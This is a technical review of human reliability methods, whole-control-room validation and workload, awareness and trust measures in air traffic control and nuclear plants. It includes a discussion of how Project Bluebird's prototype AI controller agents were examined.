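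CARA, the Controller Action Reliability Assessment, adapts HEART to air traffic control. Barry Kirwan and Huw Gibson developed it for EUROCONTROL in the 2000s, keeping HEART's formula but replacing the generic tasks with controllers' tasks such as monitoring for conflicts, solving them and issuing instructions. CARA gives a far lower error probability to responding to a unique and trusted signal that the controller can both see and hear than to noticing a visual change on the display. An analyst assessing the tower at Reagan National would have had trouble justifying the lower figure. Controllers there could see and hear the conflict alert, but they heard it often and had reason to doubt it.

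The NRC's newest method is the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), which it published in several versions from 2017 onwards. The version for assessing events and plant conditions distinguishes between crews that run out of time and crews that have enough time but make errors in detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding, acting or coordinating with other teams.

error probability = 1 − (1 − chance of running out of time) × (1 − chance of going wrong despite having time)

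The time term matters for automation because operators often need longer to take over from a tool. Suppose a controller takes 60 seconds on average to notice and resolve a conflict that the tool has missed, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, and has 100 seconds available. If the times follow a normal distribution, the controller runs out of time in 2.3 per cent of cases. Including a 1 per cent chance of error when there is enough time, the total chance of failure is about 3 per cent. If long use of the tool raises the average to 80 seconds, the controller is too slow in 16 per cent of cases and the total rises to 17 per cent. This calculation quantifies the National Research Council panel's margin between the time needed for recovery and the time available.

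IDHEAS also combines most conditions by adding their effects, whereas HEART multiplies them. Two conditions that each raise errors fivefold give a combined factor of 9 in IDHEAS (1 + 4 + 4) and 25 in HEART. Data are needed to establish which is more accurate, and the difference is large enough to determine whether a design passes.

### Predictions against real crews

In the 1990s, Kirwan had 30 British assessors use THERP, HEART or a related method to estimate the error probabilities of 30 tasks for which he had real data. About 72 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of 10 of the true value, and 38 per cent within a factor of 3. So when HEART gives an estimate of 0.015, the true value could easily be 0.005 or 0.05.

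A tougher test followed at the Halden research simulator in Norway, a full-scope replica of a nuclear control room. Fourteen licensed crews dealt with a ruptured tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive water leak out of the reactor's cooling circuit. Each crew worked through an easy version and a hard one, in which a broken steam line and failed radiation readings hid the usual signs. Without seeing the results, about a dozen teams of analysts, most using different methods, predicted how likely crews were to fail at each action and why. A later phase repeated the exercise with a loss of the water supply to the steam generators.

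In the easy version, 1 of 14 crews failed to identify and isolate the damaged steam generator within the time allowed, compared with 7 in the hard version. The most difficult action involved a relief valve that had stuck partly open while its indicator showed it closed. None of the 7 crews that faced this problem ordered the backup valve shut within the 5 minutes allowed.

The methods distinguished hard actions from easy ones reasonably well, and the better analyses predicted much of what would give crews trouble. The numerical estimates were weaker, commonly differing between teams by a factor of 10 for the same action and sometimes by about 100. Several methods also underestimated the chance of failure on the hardest actions. No method was best throughout. Because most methods had only one team applying them, the study could not show whether the differences came from the methods or from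 the people using them.

A later study at an American plant's training simulator was designed to separate the two. Four crews worked through three scenarios, and at least two teams of analysts applied each of four methods. Teams using the same method still produced probabilities that differed substantially, sometimes by a factor of 10 or more. Much of the spread came from the stage before any calculation, when analysts decide what the crew will see, how they will read the procedure and how much time they will have. Teams that make different assumptions at this stage will look up different numbers in the same table.

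Neither study has enough crews to confirm a small probability of error. If all 14 crews succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With four crews it could be 53 per cent. The studies can show that an estimate of 0.001 is far too low when half the crews get an action wrong. But when every crew gets it right, they can't distinguish 0.001 from 0.01, and most safety cases depend on values like these. To get larger samples, the NRC and researchers in South Korea have been collecting results from operators' routine simulator training.

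### The dispute over "error"

Some safety researchers, of whom Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel are the best known, think error analysis starts from the wrong concept. They argue that "error" is a judgement people make after they know how things turned out. Hollnagel has experience with the approach he criticises, since he devised CREAM, one of the six techniques that Shorrock and Kirwan rated.

Reagan National gives their argument some support. The NTSB found that controllers there had relied on visual separation for years, and that its repeated success made it harder to notice when it was failing. FAA auditors visiting in 2023 saw many helicopters fly close to arriving aircraft without the controller telling either crew about the other, but nobody recorded a string of errors that year leading towards an accident. Controllers had to fit in more arrivals than the tower could comfortably handle,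 so they diverted jets to runway 33 and trusted pilots to see each other, which on most nights an observer would have called skilled work.

Hollnagel concludes that analysts should study ordinary work, because the same adjustments produce both the many successes and the rare failures. If a task has an error probability of 0.001, a study of errors leaves out 999 of every 1,000 cases. Dekker and Hollnagel also doubt that errors can be counted the way pump failures can. Hollnagel and René Amalberti once had human factors specialists and controllers observe live air traffic control together, using the same list of errors. The two groups disagreed about what they had seen, and the controllers regarded some of the errors the specialists recorded as deliberate ways of managing a heavy workload.

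These are serious objections to classifying errors after an accident. They are weaker against studies like Halden's, in which researchers avoid hindsight by deciding beforehand what counts as failure and then counting how many crews fail. The criterion may still be a poor one. Some crews that missed the time limit in the hard scenario were slow and thorough, and went on to deal with the leak. At Reagan National, the rule about safety alerts also existed before the accident, but it applies when a controller is aware of aircraft that "in your judgment" are too close. An investigator who wants to call a missing alert an error therefore has to decide what the controller ought to have judged.

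Reliability engineers reply that somebody still has to make decisions that depend on how often operators fail. A regulator may need to decide whether an operator can safely be left to start a pump by hand or whether the plant must pay for automatic starting. A regulator who refuses to estimate the operator's failure rate is in effect assuming either that operators never fail or that they always do. Even a rough estimate makes the assumption explicit, and engineers can vary it to see whether the decision changes.

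This reply is convincing for the many decisions that would come out the same across a tenfold range of error probabilities. It is much less convincing when a design passes at 0.01 and fails at 0.03, because two competent teams using the same method can differ by more than that. Final tests of complete control rooms with real crews involve too few crews to distinguish between such close probabilities either.

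Opinion in air traffic control has moved some way towards the critics. Shorrock and Hollnagel helped write a 2013 EUROCONTROL white paper that urged the industry to study how things go right as well as how they go wrong. The review *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* similarly concludes that research on error has been useful, but that human factors as a whole should shift its attention from individual errors to the failures of whole systems.

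### Adding automation and AI advice

The older methods treat a tool mainly as part of the operator's surroundings. TRACEr has a category for errors in using equipment, and HEART analysts can allow for misleading displays or poor feedback. IDHEAS goes further. Its 20 influences on performance include the transparency of automatic systems, meaning whether operators can tell what a system is doing and why. As of 2026, these methods still deal with AI advice mainly in this way. Some researchers have also tried using large language models to help the analyst, for instance by choosing IDHEAS's base probabilities from a description of the task. This speeds up the work but supplies no new data on operators.

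*Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) sorts problems with automation itself into four classes. A part, such as a sensor, may break. The tool may work as designed but in a situation its designers did not foresee. It may coordinate badly with the operator, for example by acting on information that the operator can't see. Or several automatic functions may interfere with each other or compete for the operator's attention. The scheme can help designers search for problems, but it does not include probabilities.

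One of their examples shows why probabilities will be hard to add. Boeing's MCAS software contributed to two 737 MAX crashes by pushing the plane's nose down when a faulty sensor indicated a stall. Designers and test pilots had expected crews to handle a software failure with an existing checklist. But the faulty sensor also set off many other alarms, so pilots were trying to diagnose several problems at once when the software began to act. In THERP's terms, the software's failure and the crew's failure were strongly dependent, but the designers had treated the crew as a nearly independent safeguard.

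A similar problem arises with AI advice, where the natural error probability is the fraction of wrong advice that operators follow. In the Berlin experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, it was 9 in 44 for students who had not seen the aid fail and 2 in 44 for those who had. If an aid is wrong once in 100 cases, and this is often enough for operators to behave like the second group, they will act on wrong advice about once in 2,200 cases. If developers make the aid ten times as reliable, and its failures become so rare that operators behave like the first group, they will act on wrong advice about once in 4,900 cases. A safety case that kept the operators' error probability fixed would show a tenfold improvement, when the real one was little more than twofold.

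## Testing the whole control room at work

If operators follow bad advice more often when an aid is seldom wrong, then improving the aid changes how they use it, so an evaluator can't measure the operators once, measure the aid once and multiply the results. In the early 1980s Erik Hollnagel and David Woods argued that researchers should study a person and a machine working together as a single unit, the joint cognitive system. An evaluator who accepts this gives real crews realistically difficult work, lets them use their own tools and procedures, and judges how well the whole system performs.

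### One system or two

Hollnagel and Woods define a cognitive system as anything that can change its behaviour based on experience to reach its goals. This could be a controller, a controller with a radar screen, or an entire operations room, and the evaluator chooses the boundary to suit the question. The University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering* presents co-agency as the central idea, meaning that people and machines act together, so researchers have to consider them together. In *Improving Air Traffic Control by Proving New Tools*, Rudisill applied this approach to decision aids for controllers and used it to set milestones for evaluating the future joint system.

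The older approach is to divide the work between people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts compared what each does well, to help designers allocate tasks in air traffic control. Lisanne Bainbridge later pointed out that when designers automate whatever they can, the operator is left with the tasks nobody knew how to automate, which are often the hardest, and gets little practice at them. Such a design could still pass if the software were tested on its routine tasks and the operator, starting fresh, on the hard ones. Neither test would show whether the operator can take over partway through a problem that the software has been handling alone.

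Controllers have taken up the joint view through their international federation, IFATCA. Its *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group* (2024) proposes to stop using levels of automation altogether. It argues that such scales treat the person and the machine as separate, and that the European version ends in full automation, with no operator left. A federation of controllers has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The report's case against using a scale as a plan is strong, because nothing in a ten-level list shows that level 8 is better than level 5. Its case against using a scale as a description is weaker, because an evaluator comparing two conflict tools still has to record that one proposes a turn and the other only flags the conflict.

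The joint view also changes what counts as a failure. Most experiments on automation failure make the tool miss something or stop. Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson, who study nuclear operators, argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023) that such narrow definitions limit what models of human performance can explain. They reviewed three aviation safety events that do not fit the narrow definition and proposed a wider classification. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, proposes widening it further to cover systems of several people and several machines. The 737 MAX crashes suggest why this matters for testing, because a test in which the software stopped working would not have reproduced the combination of false data and competing alarms that the pilots faced.

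### The nuclear regulator's procedure

To test a whole control room, somebody has to choose the conditions, people and measures, and decide what performance is good enough. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has answered these questions in detail for integrated system validation, the final test of a new or rebuilt control room. Its staff use the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012) to review the tests that companies seeking approval design and run. According to O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026), that document still contains the detailed review procedures. A workshop paper from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021) explains that ordinary validation tests whether a product meets its users' needs, while integrated validation tests it in combination with the products, services and systems around it.

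The applicant first chooses a sample of operating conditions, because nobody can check or simulate everything that might happen in a plant. The sample determines which displays and controls the applicant inspects and which scenarios the crews face. Before the crews run the scenarios, the applicant checks that operators have every display and control their tasks in those conditions require, and that the displays follow design guidelines. The sample includes normal running, accidents, and failures of the automation and the displays. It also includes every human action that the plant's risk analysis identifies as important, and some periods in which operators have to watch an automatic system that matters for safety. The circumstances vary too, for example with a burst of alarms after a quiet spell, or work on a night shift. Some scenarios should provoke errors so that the evaluator can see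 whether the crew notices and recovers.

The NRC also wants the test to include problems that the written procedures do not fully address. Its example is a ruptured steam generator tube when the radiation monitors have failed, which closely resembles the hard scenario at Halden, where half the crews did not isolate the damaged generator in time. Applicants who want to pass have a reason to leave such cases out, so the NRC tells them not to fill the test with scenarios that they expect to go well, that are easy to run, or that match textbook accidents crews already know.

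Each scenario has a script that gives the starting state, what fails and when, how many people are on shift, and the rule for ending the run. Operators will want to phone colleagues elsewhere in the plant, so testers play those colleagues. The testers prepare answers to likely questions because an improvised reply might give away the diagnosis.

The crews should be licensed operators who vary in age and experience, like the people who will work in the control room. The applicant should not use members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, or crews known for performing well. The crews train as ordinary staff would until their performance stops improving, but they do not practise the test scenarios. Training them for this long addresses a problem in the FAA's study of conflict tools by Willems and Heiney, where controllers trained for three days and it was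 unclear whether the tool itself added to their workload or they were still learning to use it.

The simulator has to match the real control room closely. It should include displays that the scenarios don't call for, because neighbouring displays affect how people use the ones they need. The NRC also mentions matching the noise of the air-handling units.

### What passes and what only explains

Applicants measure performance at several levels, starting with the plant. The table shows how an applicant might apply them to a ruptured tube.

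| Level | Possible measure | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Whether the damaged generator overfills | Pass/fail |
| Main task | Time taken to isolate the damaged generator | Pass/fail |
| Handling the interface | Time spent finding the right display | Diagnostic |
| Situation awareness | Whether operators can name the damaged generator when asked | Diagnostic |
| Workload | NASA-TLX score | Diagnostic |
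| Physical fit | Whether operators can see and reach what they need | Diagnostic |

Pass/fail measures determine whether the applicant has validated the design, while diagnostic measures help explain why a crew did well or badly. The NRC lets applicants decide which measures belong in which group, but they must label each one, set a criterion for it and explain where the criterion comes from. The best source is an engineering requirement, such as the time before the steam generator overfills. Applicants may also compare the results with a control room that the regulator already accepts, with many older control rooms, or with a level set by experts. Criteria for the operator's state, such as workload, usually have to come from one of these weaker sources because no engineering calculation gives the highest tolerable score.

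Whether a measure is diagnostic or pass/fail matters most when results at different levels conflict. Suppose every crew isolates the generator in time, but the operators' average workload score is 85, above the applicant's limit of 70. If workload is a diagnostic measure, the design can still pass, but the high score becomes what the NRC calls a human engineering discrepancy, which the applicant has to assess. If workload is a pass/fail measure, the applicant has to resolve the discrepancy before the design is accepted.

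Applicants also have to check whether different measures of the same thing agree. If operators' questionnaires show good awareness but an observer's ratings show poor awareness, the applicant should find out why. The NRC asks for a margin of error because performance may vary more in the plant than in the test. It warns that testers can give crews unintended cues, and that operators may try harder because somebody is watching, or behave as they think the testers want.

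The applicant decides which of the discrepancies found in the test to correct. It must correct any that could cut the plant's safety margin below an acceptable level, and any others that might affect safety unless it can justify leaving them. It must analyze the discrepancies together as well as individually, because a slow display, an ambiguous label and a badly placed alarm might each be tolerable but could jointly delay a diagnosis by several minutes. One mislabelled control may also be a sign that there are more.

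After a correction, the applicant normally repeats the kind of test that found the problem. If integrated validation found it, people who took part in earlier evaluations or helped in the pilot study should not take part in the repeat, so a plant with five or six crews could soon run out of fresh ones. Even a perfect score from so few crews is limited evidence.

This is the kind of late test that Woods and Nadine Sarter called a fig leaf. The NRC recommends testing throughout the design process, but it classes the earlier tests as part of interface design and uses "validation" only for tests of the finished product. Idaho National Laboratory, in a report for utilities modernising their control rooms, argues for using verification and validation methods throughout the design process. That approach is better for faults that cost less to fix early, but the final test is still needed because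 problems between the displays, the procedures and the crew may appear only when all of them are complete.

Simulators also leave out parts of the real job. The NRC asks applicants to record the limits of their tests, such as the absence of conflicts between productivity and safety. Such a conflict contributed to the danger at Reagan National. A simulation with the same aircraft and screens, but without the pressure to fit in arrivals, could have made relying on visual separation look much safer.

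### What controllers do with their tools

Researchers have to watch people at work to see how they work under everyday pressure. Ethnographers do this, and also talk to people about what they are doing. John Hughes, Richard Bentley and colleagues studied British controllers this way in the early 1990s, and Diane Vaughan studied American ones between 1998 and 2003. Both studies produced many findings about how controllers cooperate, but neither found trust in technology to be an important issue, perhaps because the controllers' main tools were still fairly simple.

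Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, returned to the subject now that British controllers use software to predict conflicts. They observed work in two operations rooms, watched trainees in simulators and held discussions with 12 controllers. One controller recalled that when an aircraft needed to climb, a tool would show many possible conflicts, at least half of which were never conflicts. The skill was in "weeding out" the spurious ones. Another thought 90 per cent of what a tool did was "spot on", but knew to be careful in some situations: "I've been caught out here before."

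Procter and Rouncefield describe this knowledge as a map with contours that mark where a tool deserves more or less trust. Most controllers in EUROCONTROL's trials of its trust questionnaire called trust all or nothing, but they also had varying confidence in automation. Both accounts seem to describe people who decide case by case whether to use a tool.

In the later study, *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) explain how controllers make that decision. Controllers remember cases in which the tool misled them or a colleague, and they use their understanding of how it works to guess when it might go wrong. If they have doubts, they check its output against their other tools. They are also trained not to rely on tools alone for a decision.

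This last kind of check depends on the other tools being independent. The conflict detection that Procter and Rouncefield describe works from the record of instructions controllers have issued. If a controller forgets to enter an instruction, a second tool that uses the same record will make the same error. The radar picture can still expose the mistake, because it shows what the aircraft are doing. An evaluator who sees a controller consult two displays therefore needs to know whether the displays share a source before counting the second look as a check.

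Controllers pass much of this knowledge to each other. They work in watches, groups that follow the same shift pattern, and share tips about levels, short cuts and the tools' weak points. One controller told the researchers that different watches use and interpret their equipment differently. This complicates the choice of crews for a validation test, because ten controllers from one watch might all have learned the same way of checking a tool, making their results too uniform to represent the whole centre.

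Controllers judge their colleagues in a similar way and adapt to them, which an evaluator cannot see by testing one controller with one tool. With an experienced colleague whose style they know, they leave more unspoken and use short cuts that move aircraft through the sector faster. With a newly qualified colleague, they spell out their intentions and work more formally, relying on the training system's assurance that the newcomer is competent. They also notice how busy others are and time their requests to suit.

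Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an AI tool can be useful without being perfect, provided that controllers can recognise its weak points. That is plausible for tools that err often and in familiar ways. It is less reassuring for a tool that is wrong once in 10,000 cases, because a controller may work for months without learning its weak points. Those weak points may also change each time developers retrain the software. Observation can't show how many errors controllers fail to notice, and accidents are so rare that many bad predictions could go undetected.

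Fieldwork shows why a validation result can go out of date. IFATCA distinguishes work as prescribed, which managers can write down, from work as done, which includes improvisation and short cuts. It wants designers to study both before they build a tool, then test the tool in scenarios that gradually increase to its maximum capacity, for instance with heavy traffic and bad weather. It gives no pass mark for these tests, which makes its advice much less useful to a regulator than the NRC's. But it adds that controllers often discover faults only after a tool enters service, and that their workarounds then become normal practice. The system in use then differs from the one that was tested. The NRC addresses this with a programme that monitors human performance after validation, to maintain confidence in the design.

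### An examination for AI agents

Procter and Rouncefield did their fieldwork for Project Bluebird, in which NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute are developing AI agents that can control traffic. The project's examination, which Carvell and colleagues adapted from the NATS basic course, applies part of the whole-system approach by using realistic traffic and expert observers. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, argue that automated methods alone can't assess the agents adequately because they miss the judgements that trained controllers make about a situation.

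An instructor watches each of the agent's three 30-minute runs and writes a report, grading safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale from "fully achieved" to "not achieved". A certified assessor then reads the reports together and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in all four to pass. There is no fixed pass mark. A small isolated slip is unlikely to fail a candidate, but a repeated flaw in technique may.

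Carvell and colleagues examined two prototypes, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules that its developers based on expert interviews and training materials. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient flight paths that meet its safety constraints.

| Agent and date | Met the standard in | Fell short in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
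| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

The written reports helped the developers as much as the grades did. In January the assessor noted three cases in which Hawk's aircraft had not reached the level agreed with the next sector, and found that Hawk's plans did not always take account of the overall traffic situation. The developers changed Hawk to spot conflicts earlier and to position aircraft in advance. In August every aircraft left at its agreed level. Some of the improvement may be specific to the test, since both rounds seem to have used the same three exercises and the developers had read detailed criticism of the first attempt.

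Neither agent let aircraft come closer than the minimum, yet both failed on safety. The assessor counted one unsafe instruction by Hawk and six failures to ensure separation. Under the course's rule, an instruction must keep aircraft apart without any further instructions, even when events don't go as predicted. For example, an aircraft may have three minutes to climb 5,000 feet so that it passes safely above another aircraft crossing its path. At 2,000 feet a minute it climbs 6,000 feet and the two pass safely. A heavier aircraft that manages only 1,500 feet a minute climbs 4,500 feet, and separation is lost. An agent that relies on the faster climb may finish the exercise without an incident, but an instructor will still mark the instruction as unsafe.

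The instructors were right not to accept the clean record as proof. Ninety minutes without a loss of separation is compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a true rate as high as one every half hour. An evaluator gets many more observations by judging each instruction than by waiting for something to go wrong.

### How far the instructors agree

The grades are instructors' opinions, so the Bluebird team tested how well instructors agreed. It replayed 19 scenarios of about 30 minutes, some controlled by human trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors score each one independently. The average Spearman correlation between instructors, which compares how they rank the performances, was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. If the scores contained no ties, 0.59 would mean that two instructors put a random pair of performances in the same order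 about seven times in ten, compared with five times in ten by guessing.

The team also reports a Kendall's W of 0.64. This statistic measures agreement across a whole group from 0 to 1, but it follows almost directly from the average correlation. For seven instructors,

W = (1 + 6 × 0.59) ÷ 7 = 0.65.

The two figures are therefore one finding. To show that it was not due to chance, the team shuffled the instructors' scores many times, and the real figures lay far outside the shuffled ones. This rules out random grading, which few people would have suspected. The more useful result is that the instructors agreed about agents as consistently as they did about trainees, because unfamiliar machine behaviour could easily have confused them.

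The average score from seven instructors would be much more reliable than one instructor's score. By the standard formula for averaging, its reliability would be about 7 × 0.59 ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.59), or 0.91. In the examination, though, a single instructor watches each run, so the single-instructor reliability of 0.59 applies. Three runs and an independent assessor help, but the assessor judges from the instructors' reports. A developer could reduce the uncertainty cheaply by having several instructors grade recordings of the same runs.

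Agreement also doesn't prove that the instructors are right. They all teach at one college and share its idea of good technique. When Hollnagel and René Amalberti had specialists and controllers observe the same traffic, the disagreement was between the two professions. Falcon scored worse than Hawk on controlling partly because its optimised paths looked less like the methods the college teaches. If Falcon were to work alone, the lower score might penalise a good solution for being unfamiliar. If it is to work beside people, the instructors have a better case, because controllers cooperate most smoothly with colleagues whose style they can anticipate. Bluebird seems to be moving in that direction. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a plan to grade another agent on four competencies, with interpretability replacing controlling, and to have instructors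 judge how human-like its solutions are.

### The missing controller

The examination still tests the agent alone. Its designers left out radio communication and human factors, and they fixed most agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance. They also excluded warning pilots about nearby traffic, which the controller at Reagan National failed to do for the jet. An agent could pass without showing that it can give such warnings, or that a controller can tell when it is about to make a mistake.

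Procter and Rouncefield outline two ways to use an agent. It could control the sector while a controller supervises and steps in when necessary, or it could recommend actions for the controller to accept or reject. To test supervision, evaluators could insert occasional unsafe instructions into the agent's output and record whether the controller stops them in time. To test recommendations, they could have the same controllers work comparable traffic with and without the agent, and ask instructors to grade both performances on the existing scale. Pepper and colleagues' simulator can already support part of this work, because a person can control one sector while an agent controls the next. This setup would test how the two hand over aircraft, but not whether the person can supervise the agent.

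Supervising agents would also change the controller. British controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to keep their validation for a sector. If agents did most of the controlling, regulators would have to decide whether hours spent watching them count. An examination in the first week could not show how a year of watching affects a controller's ability to take over.

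## Do workload, awareness and trust scores predict performance?

Every crew in a validation test might isolate a leaking steam generator in time but rate its workload as very high. The validation team should worry if crews with high ratings tend to fail later, when the scenario is harder or the automation malfunctions. Otherwise the ratings only record how the session felt to the crews. Human factors researchers have argued since the early 2000s about whether scores for workload, situation awareness and trust deserve the weight evaluators give them. There is now enough evidence to say roughly how well these scores predict performance.

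### Folk models

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that their field tended to treat everyday notions as scientific explanations. Their main example was complacency. Suppose a controller misses a conflict that the tool also missed, and an investigator blames complacency but has only the miss as evidence. This relabels the miss without identifying which display the controller neglected or for how long. The explanation also can't turn out to be wrong, because if the controller had caught the conflict, the investigator would have said there was no complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel added that people easily extend such terms to situations they were never meant to describe.

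They wanted researchers to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance. An evaluator would start with a model of what the job essentially requires and use its parameters to decide what to measure. For a conflict predictor, the evaluator might record how long a controller goes without checking pairs of aircraft for which the tool has raised no alert, instead of asking how the controller feels about the tool.

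Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied that a large body of experiments supports all three concepts. Researchers can measure them through behaviour, bodily signals and ratings, model them on a computer, and show that a claim about them is false. The three authors also insisted that the concepts are distinct from performance. For example, a SAGAT question about which of two aircraft is lower measures situation awareness. Researchers can check the answer against the simulator, and a controller can get it wrong even when every aircraft stays safely apart.

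The reply is much less convincing for complacency, because researchers have usually inferred it from missed failures, as Moray and Inagaki had already objected. It also doesn't help with accident reports, because an investigator without scores must work backwards from the outcome. In 2015 Dekker warned that investigators and courts were accusing operators of "losing situation awareness". *Broken components versus broken systems*, a response to Dekker, argued that systems, rather than individuals, lose awareness. On this view, evaluators should study how information moves between controllers, displays and software.

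Evaluators collect workload, awareness and trust scores because they expect them to indicate how well people will do the job. It isn't enough that these qualities are measurable and distinct from performance, because the same is true of traits irrelevant to the job, such as a controller's height.

### What awareness scores predict

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) brings together 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies. It lists 38 instruments and finds little evidence on the quality of most of them. In most studies, operators' ratings of their own awareness did not correlate with SAGAT or SPAM scores, and they seem to reflect the operator's confidence and workload instead. Trained observers tend to agree less about awareness than about skills they can see, such as communication. Very few instruments measure the awareness of a whole system, although the response to Dekker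 called for such measures. The review recommends SAGAT as the best current practice.

Its case for SAGAT rests on two reviews by Endsley, who invented the method. The more important one, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021), compares SAGAT with SPAM.

| | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that detected an expected difference in awareness | 85.5% of 152; 94% of the 64 that followed the prescribed procedure | 64% |
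| Studies in which the questions harmed performance or raised workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |

The prescribed procedure is to freeze each run at least two or three times, at random moments, and to score each question or level of awareness separately. Willems and Heiney instead asked a single round of questions at the end of each run. Endsley linked this departure, among others, to lower sensitivity, and it may partly explain why the study's awareness results showed only trends.

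A measure that detects a difference in awareness may not predict performance, because a new display could change what controllers know without changing how well they control. Endsley judged SAGAT and SPAM about equal at predicting performance, although SAGAT did better according to the 2026 review.

Endsley measured prediction in an unusual way. Endsley gave a study full marks if at least one of its correlations between awareness and performance was positive and statistically significant. To estimate the size of the link, Endsley averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so, reasoning that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance.

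Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, worked out what this does. The median study had 24 participants. If the true correlation is 0.29, a single test in a study of that size has a 41 per cent chance of reaching significance. A study that runs three tests, the median number, reaches it at least once with probability

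1 − (1 − 0.41)³ = 0.79

and it gets the same full marks as a study in which all three tests succeed. Even if awareness had no connection with performance, such a study would get full marks about 14 per cent of the time.

Bakdash and colleagues then put back the correlations that the filter removes, 124 of the 241 in the 38 papers they could use, and the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 of the papers had tested another 139 associations without reporting their values. The drop was smaller for SPAM than for SAGAT, so SAGAT's advantage in detecting differences doesn't seem to carry over to prediction.

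Bakdash, Marusich, Cox and colleagues (2021) later published a full meta-analysis of 678 correlations from 77 papers. They estimated the average correlation at 0.26, with a plausible range for individual results from −0.15 to 0.60. Yuan, Zhao and Jia (2026) pooled 87 studies and also found a positive association, which they described as moderate.

If scores and performance are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.26 means that, of two operators picked at random, the one with the better awareness score also performs better about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The figure is 70 per cent at a correlation of 0.60 and 45 per cent at −0.15.

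A defender of awareness has a fair answer to this. Noise in either measurement weakens a correlation, according to the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the awareness score × reliability of the performance score).

In one study of nursing students, the internal consistency of SAGAT scores was estimated at between 0.37 and 0.72. If reliability were 0.4 for awareness scores and 0.7 for performance scores, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.7), or about 0.26. So awareness may matter a good deal to performance even if awareness scores predict it poorly. Evaluators have only the scores, though, so they would still be unable to predict performance well from them.

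These numbers partly support each side of the 2004 dispute. The correlation would be close to 1 if awareness were just another name for performance, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens were right that the two are distinct. Researchers can also test the claim that awareness helps performance, provided that they count the results that go against it. But Endsley's theory holds only that awareness makes good performance more likely, and it does not specify how low a correlation would disprove it. Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint about refutation is therefore still partly justified.

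### When workload and performance part ways

Workload ratings are unlikely to track performance closely, since operators with spare capacity can keep up their results by trying harder. Yeh and Wickens described this kind of dissociation in 1988.

A low rating can also be bad news. In simulated air combat, pilots who had a poor grasp of the tactical situation showed low workload and performed badly, because they did not realise that they should have been working harder. Any one rating therefore has at least two readings:

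| | Good performance | Poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| Low rating | The operator has capacity to spare | The operator may not have noticed the problem |
| High rating | Extra effort is protecting the result | The operator is overloaded |

The controllers at the Hughes Technical Center who left tasks unfinished in heavy traffic and gave moderate ratings on average come closest to the top right of this table.

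A higher workload rating may even accompany better use of a tool. Researchers at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) had 24 army aviators work with automation that took over tasks based on a model of their workload. Some sessions used displays that made the automation more transparent. The researchers expected transparency to reduce workload, but it increased workload, and the effect was large. The displays may have been cluttered, or the aviators may have been reading the extra information and thinking about it, as careful operators should. The Berlin students who caught the aid's false diagnosis also checked more thoroughly, which takes effort.

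Workload ratings are useful for predicting what will happen when demand increases. If controllers handle 12 aircraft equally well with two designs but rate their workload at 45 with design A and 65 with design B, design B should fail first as traffic grows to 16 or 20 aircraft. An evaluator can check this in the same simulator by adding aircraft until controllers begin to leave tasks undone. Without this test, the ratings support only a guess about how much more traffic controllers could handle.

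### Trust and use

In 2009 Janice Langan-Fox and colleagues reviewed human factors measurement for air traffic control and concluded that researchers had studied awareness and workload widely but had neglected trust, stress and boredom. By 2024 there were many dozens of instruments for measuring trust, according to Chiou's *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*. Chiou thinks the main difficulty is less defining trust than turning the definition into something practitioners can measure. One recent tool adapts the standards US intelligence agencies use to judge their analysts' reports. Its scores correlate surprisingly well with those from established trust questionnaires. This may mean that the tool measures trust, or that all of these instruments partly measure a general good opinion of the system.

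Established questionnaires don't always agree with each other either. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed four experiments in which 129 students used an imperfect alerting system in a simple flight simulation. The students had filled in both Jian's scale and a newer one by Eric Chancey and colleagues, which covers what the automation does, how it works and why its designers built it. The reanalysis tested which answers rose and fell together.

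Jian's and Chancey's trust scales were only weakly related. Within Jian's scale, the trust items and the distrust items formed separate factors, and distrust did not predict any of the three parts of Chancey's scale. Someone can score high on both trust and distrust. For example, a controller might rely on a colleague and still double-check that colleague's work. Evaluators who reverse the distrust items and average all twelve items are therefore combining two different attitudes in one score.

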